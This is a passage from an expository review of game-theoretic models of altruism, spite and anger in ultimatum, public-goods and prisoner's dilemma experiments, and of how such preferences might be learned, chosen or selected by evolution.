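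All of the model's numbers were now fixed, so the earlier moves could test its predictions. The model predicts that even a spiteful Ann will pass at move 1, because passing is worth 49 cents to her and taking is worth 33 cents. A normal Ann should take at move 3, where taking is worth $1.55 and passing is worth $1.40. The players behaved much as predicted. The main discrepancy is at move 2, where about half of the second players took the money. The model could explain this only if normal players were indifferent between taking and passing, but in the model they gain 9 cents by passing.

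Levine measures how badly a theory fits by how much money players lose by not making the choices that would be best for them under that theory. He puts the average loss at about 1.5 cents per player per game for his own model and 14.5 cents for a model with selfish players. The losses in his table add up to about 2.2 cents for his model, but the selfish model still fits much worse. It does badly because so many people pass at the last move that a selfish player should pass earlier in the game too. At move 3, for example, Ann earns $1.80 on average by passing and $1.60 by taking.

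### Why competition hides attitudes

Roth and colleagues also ran a market game, in which nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. By round 7, the price was always $9.95 or $10, as a model with selfish players predicts. Levine shows that his spiteful population could produce the same prices.

Suppose a buyer has a weight of w on everyone else's money, bids x, and wins with probability p. If she wins, she gets 10 − x and the seller gets x. If she loses, the seller and another buyer share the $10. Her bid is therefore worth

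p × (10 − x + w × x) + (1 − p) × 10w = 10w + (1 − w) × p × (10 − x)

The term 10w doesn't depend on her bid, so if w is below 1, she maximizes p × (10 − x), as a selfish buyer would. Losing the auction only passes the gain to someone else, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game can destroy it. Levine proves that such equilibria exist for any mixture of attitudes, though there may be others.

Competition between responders has a similar effect, because refusing an offer doesn't hurt the proposer if someone else accepts it. Cox and Sadiraj discuss a 1997 experiment in which a proposer offered part of 50 French francs to five responders, who had each stated the least they would accept. The share of responders willing to accept an offer of zero rose from 13 percent in the first round to 67 percent in the fifth. Even so, 8 of the 12 proposers offered at least 10 francs. Cox and Sadiraj attribute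 this to altruism, since nearly every group included someone who would have accepted zero. But players learned only their own payoffs, so the proposers may not have known how little they could safely offer.

Prices that look like the result of selfish behavior are poor evidence that people are selfish. Fehr and Charness (2025) make the same point about the field as a whole in their review *Social Preferences*. They also note that the same people may give money away in one game and pay to reduce another player's payoff in the next, which no fixed weight, positive or negative, can explain.

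### Contributions to a public good

Levine's last test uses a public-goods experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker. Players could keep their tokens or put them into a common pool, which paid every member of the group a fraction g of each token. In a group of n players, contributing a token costs a player 1 − g and gives the others (n − 1) × g in total. She contributes if her weight on them is at least (1 − g)/((n − 1) × g). Levine's altruistic players put a weight of about 0.13 on an average member of the population, and his other players have negative weights.

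| Group size | g | Weight needed | Predicted share of tokens contributed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 28% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 28% | 24% |

The model comes close to the total contributions but doesn't explain what individuals did. Most people who contributed gave only some of their tokens, whereas players in Levine's model give all or none. When g was 0.75, contributions were also slightly lower in the larger group, even though contributing takes less goodwill there. Levine thinks this may be chance, because he had only 12 observations for the smaller group. The players also stayed with the same partners from round to round, so they may have been reacting to one another's earlier contributions.

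### How common spite is

According to Levine's estimates, 72 percent of people put a negative weight on an average stranger's money. A normal player would pay up to 22 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and a spiteful one up to 69 cents. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that such people would commit massive amounts of vandalism. His figures for what the two types would pay are higher, more than 25 and 95 cents, apparently because he forgot to divide by 1 + λ.

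Levine suggested a direct test. If players could deprive a stranger of money at little cost to themselves, at least 20 percent should do so unprovoked. Charness and Rabin included such a choice in their experiments, which had 467 participants and 29 games. Player B could choose 200 for herself and 800 for A, or zero for both. One of Levine's spiteful players, who gives A's money a weight of −0.69, would choose zero for both, because 200 − 0.69 × 800 is negative. When A had made no earlier move, none of 36 subjects chose zero for both. If 20 percent of people were this spiteful, the chance of finding none among 36 would be only about 1 in 3,000. Even when A had turned down an even split, only 6 of 58 subjects did.

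Levine estimates that 72 percent of people put a negative weight on others' payoffs. Those people should refuse to raise A's payoff from 400 to 750 even when doing so costs them nothing, but only 31 percent of subjects in B's role refused. The share who refused fell to 6 percent when A had first given up a chance to take 750 and leave B with nothing. Most of the 31 percent therefore seem to have mildly objected to falling behind, an objection that disappeared once A had been kind.

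Levine reports another experiment that counts against his estimates. John Van Huyck and colleagues ran a four-player public-goods game in which players could also harm one another, and very few did. Levine considers whether spite is a wish to beat one's opponents, so that each opponent matters less when there are more of them. But dividing his negative coefficients by the number of opponents still predicts too much harm. He accepts that people may retaliate for the act itself, and not only because it reveals a bad character.

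In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, 18 percent of responders refused an unequal split from a proposer who had no choice. This result supports Levine, since it is close to his 20 percent. But these responders were still playing an ultimatum game, where refusing is an obvious way to object to a low offer.

### Anger at selfish people

Rotemberg explains refusals without assuming that most people start out spiteful. In his model, people put a small positive weight on a stranger's money, and each person expects at least a minimum weight from others. She gets angry only if someone's behaviour proves that his weight is below her minimum, and her weight on him then drops to −1.

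In Rotemberg's main example, the minimum weights people expect are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. Suppose a responder has a weight of 0.1 on the proposer's money and expects others to have a weight of at least 0.18. An offer of $4 out of $10 shows that the proposer's weight is at most about 0.175. This makes her angry, so accepting is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to her, and she refuses. About 88 percent of responders expect less than she does and accept. If the proposer offers $5, even an angry responder is willing to accept, because 5 − 5 = 0.

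The model does poorly with very low offers. It predicts that more than half of responders will accept an offer of nothing, but Rotemberg cites estimates of 33 and 15 percent. If he assumed that more responders get angry, proposers who made such an offer would earn less than $5 on average, when they could have had $5 for certain. Only proposers who enjoyed gambling or were spiteful would do that, and in his model every responder would refuse an offer from a spiteful proposer. Rotemberg therefore assumes that proposers like small gambles, but he admits that the evidence for this is mixed. If proposers' own weights are distributed like the minimum weights responders expect, the model also predicts that only about 12 percent of proposers will offer an even split, but 28 to 50 percent did in the experiments he cites.

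The model does explain why anger seldom appears in markets. A buyer who outbids a rival may want the object more, and his higher bid helps the seller as much as it hurts the rival, so outbidding the rival doesn't show that he is selfish.

An experiment by John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe also suggests that refusals are directed at the proposer. They varied an ultimatum game so that a third person received money whenever the responder refused. Rotemberg reports that the amount the third person received did not significantly affect how often responders refused. Levine had predicted that a similar change would matter. Inequity aversion doesn't fit the result well either, since a refusal could make the responder poorer than the third person.

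Rotemberg expects anger to have a much stronger effect than gratitude, and Charness and Rabin's results largely agree. About half of the subjects in role B gave up 25 to raise A's payoff from 400 to 750 when A had made no earlier move, but only 38 percent did so when A had first turned down an option that would have given A 800 and B nothing. Under Levine's formula, the share should have risen, because A's generosity should raise B's weight on A. Fewer subjects refused to help A at no loss to themselves after A had been kind, so kindness seems to have made them less hostile without making them more willing to give up some of their own payoff.

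### Estimates from larger samples

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated weights from many choices by the same people. Students in Zurich chose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and an anonymous partner 117 times, and did so again three months later. In 39 of the choices, the partner had made no earlier move. In the other 78, the partner had first been kind or unkind. Bruhin and colleagues had a computer sort 160 students into types without describing the types in advance. Three types fitted the data best:

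| Type | Share of students | Weight on someone who has more | Weight on someone who has less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 35–40% | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | negative | about 0 |

The method found no selfish type, although simulations showed that it would have detected one if it existed. Earlier studies had often classified about half their subjects as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that many of these people were moderate altruists, who will pay 15 cents, but not 50, to give a poorer person a dollar.

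Bruhin and colleagues also found that up to 20 percent of students, depending on the cost, paid to reduce someone else's money, mostly when they had less than the other person. According to the paper, students averse to being behind would pay 78 cents to make a richer partner lose a dollar, but this doesn't fit the paper's own formula. It would require a parameter of about −3.5, and the choices in the experiment can't measure anything below −3. If the paper has a sign error, the correct amount is about 30 cents. This type makes up only a tenth of the sample and shows no clear ill will towards people who have less, whereas Levine's spiteful players make up a fifth of the population and put a negative weight on almost everyone.

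After three months, 76 percent of the students were still classified as the same type. Students averse to being behind were the least stable, since only 56.5 percent of those in this group the second time had been in it the first time.

The types also helped predict behaviour in other games. In a series of trust games, a partner could leave both players with 600 points or trust the student with the decision. The student could then keep 1,200 and leave the partner with nothing, or give up some of the 1,200 so that the partner got 900. Personality, mental ability and background explained 6 percent of the variation in these choices. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 35 percent, and adding separate estimates for each of the 160 students raised it only to 37 percent.

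Some of the predictions were wrong. The estimated weights implied that students averse to being behind would never reward a partner's trust, yet they did so about as often as moderate altruists. In another game, the weights implied that neither kind of altruist would ever punish a partner who had been unkind, but both kinds did. Weights measured with a neutral partner are therefore less useful for predicting how people respond to kindness or unkindness.

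A student sample may also miss attitudes that are common in the wider population. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in Germany by Rudolf Kerschbamer and Daniel Müller, in which about two-thirds disliked both being ahead and being behind. The results may also differ because the students never had the option of an equal split.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles that used Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. The average estimates were 0.467 for the dislike of being behind and 0.331 for the dislike of being ahead. These correspond to a weight of about −0.32 on the payoff of someone who has more and 0.49 on the payoff of someone who has less. But the estimates varied widely, and about 40 percent of those for the dislike of being behind were zero or negative.

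Part of this variation depended on the task, with a greater estimated dislike of being behind in games where other players also made decisions than in choices that one person made alone. Anger at low offers may explain this difference, because Fehr and Schmidt's formula counts a responder's angry refusal as dislike of inequality. Rotemberg cites a fixed weight of −0.54 that Miguel Costa-Gomes and Klaus Zauner estimated from American ultimatum games. Bruhin and colleagues estimated a weight of about +0.10 on someone richer when they treated all their students as one average person. Weights from ultimatum games therefore can't be used to predict how people treat a stranger who has done nothing to them.

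### Attitude, belief, confusion and norms

A generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from goodwill or from a belief that the responder would reject a smaller one. The dictator game removes the second motive, because the recipient can't refuse. But dictators may still worry about what others will think. Players in Rotemberg's model would otherwise give nothing, and he suggests that dictators give because they fear someone will find out and punish them if they don't. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues did find that dictators gave less when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what.

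Cox and Sadiraj took the same precaution, and most of their dictators still gave money when each dollar they sent became three. In another of their experiments, dictators could also take up to $5 from the other player. Only 3 of 32 dictators gave anything, and 22 took money, including 18 who took the full $5. Cox and Sadiraj's curved formula can explain both results. With both parameters at 1/2, the same person would give $4 in the first experiment and take $5 in the second. But the new option may also have changed what people thought was acceptable, because giving nothing is the meanest choice in the first experiment but a fairly decent one when taking is allowed. The two experiments can't show which explanation is right.

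Some people may enjoy giving, whatever it achieves, which economists call a "warm glow". To separate this from concern for others, an experimenter can vary the benefit to others while keeping the cost to the giver the same. Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey did this in a public-goods game for four players. Levine reanalysed their data and found these shares of players contributing:

| Net cost to the giver | Each other player gains 3 | Each other player gains 15 |
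|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 3–4 | 18% | 67% |
| 1–2 | 27% | 79% |
| 0 | 88% | 86% |

Whenever giving cost something, many more people gave if it did more good, so a warm glow can't be the whole explanation. In the last row, 12 to 14 percent of players kept their token although contributing it would have cost them nothing. They may have been spiteful, careless or confused. We can't tell which from a single choice, but a long series of choices is more informative. Bruhin and colleagues left out 14 of their 174 students because those students switched back and forth between helping and not helping as the cost of helping rose, which no stable weight can explain.

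Comparing the same choice with and without an earlier move shows whether people respond to how others have treated them, but not why. B may help A less after an unkind move because she is angry, because she now thinks A is a bad person, or because she thinks unkind people don't deserve help. Asking people what they believe can help. Bruhin and colleagues had students rate how kind some of the partner's moves were, and confirmed that the moves came across as intended. But the researchers suspect that the same type of move can seem more or less kind in another game, which would explain why their estimates underpredicted punishment.

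Norms are especially hard to separate from attitudes because a person who follows a rule such as "split equally" can look as if she cares about others. In an ultimatum experiment by Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, cited by Bruhin and colleagues, 71 percent of proposers chose 10 for each player over 17 for themselves and 3 for the responder. When the experimenters replaced the equal split with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the responder, only 33 percent chose the new split over 17 to 3. If the responder is sure to accept, a fixed weight of 1 on the responder's payoff is enough for the generous choice in both cases, since the responder gains exactly what the proposer gives up. The drop could mean that many proposers follow a rule of equal division or dislike getting less than the responder. They may also have expected responders to be less angry about a 17-to-3 offer when an equal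 split was not available.

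## Attitudes that are learned, chosen or selected by evolution

Several things can look like a change of attitude. Ann may learn that Bob cares about her more than she thought, which changes her estimate of the weight he gives her payoff but not the weight itself. She may pretend to hate him to get a better deal. People with one attitude may have more children than people with another, so that attitude spreads even though no one's own attitude changes. Li's repeated games combine learning with pretending, and he calls both "relationship change".

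### Learning from the first round

In the first round of Li's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob each have a weight of 1/3, and both cooperate because each thinks the other's weight is only 1/5. Someone with a weight of 1/5 would have defected, so each sees that their estimate was too low. Li says they should raise it above 1/4 but doesn't say what they should play next.

Each player cooperated because they expected the other to defect, and the new estimate undermines that expectation. With a weight of 1/3, Ann wants to cooperate only if the chance that Bob cooperates is at most 1/4. If she thinks his weight is 2/3 or more, she defects. If both players correctly estimate the other's weight at 1/3, each cooperates a quarter of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, so both cooperate in only one round out of 16.

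Simpler ways of learning don't preserve the cooperation either. If each player expects the other to repeat the last move, they both defect in the second round, both cooperate in the third, and keep alternating, for an average of 2 points per round. If each bases this expectation on how often the other has cooperated so far, and cooperates when indifferent, they both cooperate in every fourth round and average 1.5 points.

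This game also limits what Ann can learn about Bob's weight. If Bob ever cooperates, his weight is at least 1/4, and if he ever defects, it is at most 2/3. Between those values, his move depends on what he expects her to do, so his moves in further rounds reflect his expectations as much as his weight.

Cooperation could last if the players threatened to punish defection in later rounds. Suppose they agree that whoever defects first must cooperate from then on while the other defects. The threat is credible because, with weights of 1/3, that outcome is an equilibrium of each round. Ann gets 4 in every round of mutual cooperation. If she defects, she gets 5 once and then 1.67 in every later round. She keeps cooperating if she values a payoff in the next round at least 30 percent as much as the same payoff now. For two selfish players who threaten to defect forever, the minimum is 50 percent.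 Goodwill helps here, but these players cooperate because of the threat, which Li's example leaves out.

### Using what one has learned

Fasoulakis and colleagues simulated a selfish learner facing 100 opponents, whose weights they drew at random between −1 and 1. All played the same randomly generated game, in which each player had 15 actions. Each opponent knew that the learner was selfish, computed its part of an approximate equilibrium of the transformed game, and played it for 10,000 rounds.

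The learner counted how often an opponent took each action. It then computed what an opponent would do at each weight from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and chose the weight whose predictions came closest to the counts. This worked for all 100 opponents. A prisoner's dilemma would have revealed much less, because players with quite different weights make the same choice in it.

The learner then chose an opponent for a further game, looking only for the highest payoff for itself. It picked one with a weight of −0.5:

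| Opponents | Learner's average payoff |
|---|---|
| The chosen opponent, with a weight of −0.5 | 0.545 |
| All with weights below −0.5 | 0.542 |
| All with weights above 0.5 | 0.530 |

The differences are small and come from a single random game, and Fasoulakis and colleagues had no intuitive explanation for them. Still, the differences show that a selfish player can't assume that playing against the kindest opponent will yield the highest payoff.

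Another small experiment tested whether a weight learned in one game is useful in another. One learner met an opponent three times in a game with three actions and used its estimate to predict the opponent's behaviour in a game with ten actions. It then needed 53 rounds of the larger game to identify the weight, while a learner that started with the larger game needed 706. Such transfer would be evidence that a weight is more than a redescription of one set of choices, but these opponents were programmed with fixed weights. The experiment shows how to transfer an estimate between games, but it does not show that people's attitudes are stable enough for this to be useful.

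### A weight as a bargaining position

In Li's infinitely repeated ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder divide a dollar each round. The players can't talk, but refusals carry information. If each player puts a weight of −1/2 on the other's payoff, the proposer raises his offer until the responder gets the third of the dollar she demands.

Li then lets the players choose their weights. If the responder thinks the proposer's weight is −1/2, she expects him to give up as much as two-thirds. She should therefore choose a weight of −2, which makes her refuse anything less. But the proposer can reason in the same way, and two players with weights of −2 never agree.

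Li concludes that both players have to make concessions by choosing weights above −2. That isn't enough, because with weights of −1.5 each player still demands more than 60 percent of the dollar.

In this example, "weight" has come to mean a rule for refusing offers rather than a preference. A responder who had a weight of −2 would value two-thirds for herself and one-third for the proposer at 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0, so the deal she was holding out for would be no better to her than no deal. The responder who gains wants money and only behaves as if her weight were −2. Her rule for refusing offers is a strategy, and her preferences are over money, so an ordinary repeated game with money as the payoff can describe them without any weights.

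Her strategy works only if the proposer notices it and believes she will keep it up. He can see her refusals but not her weight, and each refusal costs her money. Suppose he has been offering a third of the money and she wants two-thirds. If each round is worth 90 percent as much to her as the one before, she gains from holding out only if he gives in within six rounds. If he expects her to give in first, he will wait. In a game with a known last round, he could be sure that a responder who was only pretending would accept a small offer at the end.

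Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by losing the freedom to back down, as long as the other side knows about it. A real grudge commits its holder in this way, because they don't want to back down. It can also backfire badly, because two people who each truly put a weight of −2 on the other's payoff won't want to make any concessions.

### Hiring someone with the right attitude

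People who lack a useful attitude can sometimes delegate the decision to someone who has it. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) studies this in firms whose owners decide how to pay their managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner gains by paying the manager partly for sales. The manager then produces more than would maximize profit at the rival's current output, and a rival who knows about the contract produces less. When firms compete on price, owners want managers who keep prices high, because a rival will then raise prices too.

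The duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output shows the same effect with weights. If both firms are selfish, each earns 16. If one owner hires a manager who puts a weight of −1 on the rival's profit, that firm produces 6 units, the selfish rival cuts its output to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The other owner may want a spiteful manager too. If both managers have the same weight, it must be −1/3 for neither owner to want to change it. Each firm then earns 13.5, so both owners would be better off if neither could delegate.

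The rival must know the manager's incentives and believe that they are final. If the owner could secretly promise the manager a bonus for maximizing profit, the rival would have no reason to produce less.

### Which weights survive when everyone can see them

An owner chooses a manager's weight by calculating its effect on profit, but natural selection can produce the same weight without anyone calculating it. In the indirect evolutionary approach, people inherit preferences instead of strategies. They choose the actions they like best, but their number of descendants depends on their material payoffs. A preference is evolutionarily stable if people who have it earn higher material payoffs than any rare newcomers with a different one.

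Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, applied this approach to altruism and found that the answer depends on how the players' actions interact. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, sets out their model. Each of two players chooses an effort, and a player who chooses x while the other chooses y has a material payoff of

(m + k × y) × x − x²

The number m is positive, and k lies between −1 and 1. Each player's effort makes the other's less productive when k is negative, as when two people fish in the same lake, and more productive when k is positive. The players know each other's weights and play the Nash equilibrium of the transformed game.

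Suppose m is 10 and k is −1/2. Two selfish people each choose an effort of 4 and get a payoff of 16. Then a few spiteful people appear, who put a weight of −1/2 on the other person's payoff. Against a selfish person, a spiteful one chooses an effort of 4.52 because she wants to lower his payoff. He knows she is spiteful and cuts his effort to 3.87. The spiteful person gets about 16.02, slightly more than selfish people get from each other, so her type spreads.

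It doesn't take over, though. Two people with this much spite get only 14.8 each, whereas a selfish person gets 15.0 against one of them. If no other types appeared, the spiteful ones would stop increasing at about 13 percent of the population. The stable weight in this game is less extreme, at −1/5. The general formula is

w = k/(2 − k)

At a stable weight, a slight change in a player's attitude must neither raise nor lower that player's own payoff. Suppose Ann's attitude shifts and she fishes a little more. She was already maximizing her own payoff plus w times Bob's, so the direct effect on her payoff is −w times the effect on his. Bob also responds, changing his effort by some fraction of her change. Since the two are alike, his effort affects her payoff as much as hers affects his. The direct and indirect effects therefore cancel when w equals that fraction. In this model the fraction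 is k(1 + w)/2, and solving w = k(1 + w)/2 gives the formula w = k/(2 − k). For k = −1, this is the same −1/3 that the two owners would choose for their managers.

| k | Stable weight | Payoff if everyone is selfish | Payoff at the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | −1/5 | 16 | 15.6 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 44.4 | 46.9 |

Evolution therefore leaves the fishers worse off than selfish people would be, and it leaves the people whose efforts help each other better off. Even the second group doesn't reach its best payoff of 50, which would require a weight of 1.

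Bester and Güth allowed only weights between 0 and 1. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov later extended the model to negative weights, which represent spite. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes these results in terms of whether the players' actions help or harm each other. In this model, that is equivalent to whether one player's effort makes the other's more or less productive, since k determines both. A more general theorem by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull shows that the effect on productivity is what matters. Only a positive weight can be stable when the actions are strategic complements, meaning that a player wants to do more when the other does more, and only a negative weight can be stable when they are strategic substitutes, meaning that she wants to do less.

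When two neighbours build a shared flood wall, each one's work helps the other, but each works less if the other works more, so their actions are substitutes. Evolution then favours some spite, because a neighbour who is known to care less about the other will leave more of the work to them.

Animals can't inspect each other's preferences, but they may not need to if they can respond to each other's effort. Alger compares this model with biologists' work on negotiation, in which each animal repeatedly adjusts its effort to its partner's last effort. For example, if each animal chooses m/2 plus k(1 + w)/2 times its partner's last effort, the two settle on the same efforts as two people who know each other's weights.

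### When attitudes are hidden

Spite benefits a spiteful person in the lake only because selfish people reduce their effort in response. If they can't tell who is spiteful, they keep choosing an effort of 4. A rare newcomer with a weight of −1/2 then chooses 4.5 and gets 15.75, less than the 16 she would get by being selfish. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that selfish preferences are stable under fairly general conditions when preferences are hidden and people meet at random in a large population.

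Between these extremes, even a small chance of recognition is enough for a little spite to raise a player's average payoff in this game. Suppose a newcomer chooses 4 + d. If the other person recognizes her attitude and backs away, she gains about d/2. If not, she loses d². When d is small, d² is much smaller than d/2, so occasional gains can outweigh more frequent losses.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), studied games with finitely many actions and let players recognize each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. They found that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game when preferences are hidden, and must be efficient when they are visible. The efficiency result seems to conflict with the example of the fishers, who end up with 15.6 each when they could have had 16.7.

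Dekel and colleagues differ in allowing any preferences, not just a fixed weight. Newcomers to the lake could then treat the existing fishers as everyone else does but fish moderately with their own kind. They would do as well as the rest in most meetings and better with each other, so they would spread. A fixed weight cannot produce this behaviour, which requires different attitudes towards different people. The attitudes that evolution favours therefore depend partly on which ones the modeller allows.

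### Meeting one's own kind

Relatives share attitudes and spend time together, so a rare type may meet its own type more often than it would under random matching. Let r be the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of the same type. Among relatives, r is the relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

Alger and Weibull find that when attitudes are visible, the dividing line for stable weights is r instead of zero. They are above r when actions are complements, below r when actions are substitutes, and equal to r when neither player's best choice depends on the other's. Alger suggests that family members may therefore have evolved to be more generous where people hunted whales together than where they farmed, if farm work was easier to leave to others.

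If attitudes are hidden, the stable preference in Alger and Weibull's theory is not a weight on the other player's payoff. Write m(x, y) for the material payoff of someone who chooses x when the other player chooses y. The preference they call *Homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − κ) × m(x, y) + κ × m(x, x)

The second term is what the player would get if the other player did the same as she does. Alger compares this to Kant's idea of asking what would happen if everyone acted as you do. The stable value of κ is r. A rare newcomer who chooses z meets someone who also chooses z with probability r and otherwise meets someone who chooses x, so she gets (1 − r) × m(z, x) + r × m(z, z) on average. If z = x maximizes this average, she can't do better than the people who already choose x.

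In many games, these moral players behave like altruists with a weight of r. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and imagine both players cooperating independently with the same probability. If κ is between 1/4 and 2/3, they cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(κ + 1), the same formula that holds for altruists in the symmetric equilibrium.

Altruists and moral players can behave differently in a Stag Hunt. Suppose a hare is worth 1 and a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, while hunting stag alone brings nothing. If everyone else hunts hare, an altruist does too, because she would lose 1 by hunting stag and help nobody. A moral player with a κ of 1/2 values hunting stag at 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, so she switches to stag. In a population where r is 1/2, people who hunt stag do get 1.5 on average, so they can displace altruists who hunt hare.

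Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, deny that evolution generally favours moral players over altruists. They point out that under Alger and Weibull's definition, a type is stable if it does better than newcomers in every equilibrium, so a type counts as stable even when no equilibrium exists. They give an example of this and try to restore an equilibrium by letting players randomize, which requires an additional rule for moral preferences. Under one rule, moral players can behave very differently from altruists, but then altruists can invade. Under another, no other type can invade, but every equilibrium among moral players is also an equilibrium among altruists.

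This weakens the case for a sharp contrast between altruists and moral players. The two can still differ, because altruists may have additional equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, altruists can all hunt stag in equilibrium, as moral players do, but they can also all hunt hare.

### Evolving altruists in the prisoner's dilemma

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* lets weights evolve in games with only two actions, where a small change of attitude often has no effect. A simulated population of 10,000 starts entirely selfish. Each individual knows its opponent's weight, plays an equilibrium of the transformed game and reproduces according to its material payoff. One newborn in a thousand gets a random level of altruism, from complete selfishness to complete concern for the other, but never spite.

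With T at 5, P at 1 and S at 0, cooperation evolves only if the reward R for mutual cooperation is above 4. In the standard version, where R is 3, selfish defectors remain dominant. This is because defectors replace people with moderate weights when R is below 4 but not when it is above.

Suppose R is 4.5 and a few people with a weight of 1/6 appear in a selfish population. Against selfish opponents they defect and get 1, as everyone else does. The model has players randomize whenever the game has a mixed equilibrium, so when two of these people meet, each cooperates some of the time and gets about 2.9 on average. They spread, but people with higher weights then do even better, because they always cooperate and get 4.5 both from each other and from people with a weight of 1/6. Once these unconditional cooperators are common, selfish people can get 5 from each of them and spread again. The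 population keeps cycling between the three types.

According to the paper's abstract, altruistic agents solve all the known strategic problems of games with two players and two strategies, but in the results everyone still defects in the most familiar version of the prisoner's dilemma. The paper assumes that people know each other's weights perfectly, which it describes as plausible in small groups or where people have reputations. The results are similar whether individuals meet at random or play only their neighbours.

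### Spite between groups

*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) uses "spite" for a strategy in the ultimatum game, not for a negative weight on another player's payoff. Everyone both makes and receives offers, and a spiteful player makes low offers but demands high ones. In the main example, a low offer is 0.1 of the money and a high one is 0.5.

Some players are also prejudiced. They treat other prejudiced players better, raising low offers and lowering high demands by an amount e, and treat everyone else worse. The simulations allow eight strategies, and strategies that earn more become more common. When e is below 0.2, spite almost disappears from large populations under strong selection. At 0.2, its share jumps to about half.

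The jump occurs because two prejudiced, spiteful players accept each other's offers once e reaches 0.2. When they meet, each offers 0.1 + e and demands 0.5 − e. If e is 0.15, they offer 0.25 and demand 0.35, so both offers fail and neither gets anything. If e is 0.2, they offer and demand 0.3, so both offers succeed. Patra and colleagues report that the jump doesn't occur if prejudiced players are hostile to outsiders but don't favour their own kind.

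The change is sudden partly because there are few strategies. Everyone makes one of two offers and one of two demands, so all the refusals between prejudiced, spiteful players turn into acceptances at the same value of e. If offers and demands varied more from person to person, deals would become possible at different values of e, and the rise might be more gradual.

### Attitudes that make people happier

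*The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2026) models people who gradually adopt whatever attitudes make them happiest, so happiness replaces reproduction in determining which attitudes spread. A person's happiness is the sum of her own material payoff, a share of other people's happiness, and a baseline for things such as health and security. Caring about others, or hating them, reduces how much she enjoys her own payoff.

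Suppose Ann can count up to half of Bob's happiness as her own, but if she counts the full half, she no longer enjoys her own payoff of 1. If Bob's happiness is 3, she gains 1.5 by caring about him and loses 1, so she comes to care. If his happiness is 1.5, she would gain only 0.75, so she stays selfish. If it is −3, she can gain 1.5 by hating him, because his misery then adds to her happiness. In the main examples, caring a little is never best, so people end up caring as much as they can, hating as much as they can or doing neither.

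Princepe and colleagues prove that spite can occur only if someone's baseline is negative. People with high material payoffs tend to stay selfish because they have more to lose by caring. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 and a baseline of 0.8 for both players, mutual defection is unstable because each player would be happier caring about the other. One player can end up cooperating while the other defects. The cooperator gets no material payoff but has a happiness of 1.95, not far below the defector's 2.3.

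More goodwill doesn't always increase cooperation here either. In a public-good game with 100 people, cooperation increases as the average baseline rises, then collapses once everybody cares about someone. A person who cares about a selfish neighbour ignores her own payoff entirely. If the neighbour also cares about others, her own payoff matters to her again. She would then lose 0.8 by contributing, and she values the benefit to the neighbour at only 0.7.

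These results depend on where zero happiness lies, and nobody knows how to measure happiness on a scale with a meaningful zero. Raising everyone's baseline can turn enemies into friends in this model, whereas adding a constant to everyone's payoffs changes nobody's choices when the weights on material payoffs are fixed. The model also predicts that people care most about those who are happier than they are. Bruhin and colleagues found that altruistic students put more weight on someone who had less money than on someone who had more. This doesn't refute the model, because money isn't happiness, but the two are hard to reconcile unless the students thought the poorer person was happier.
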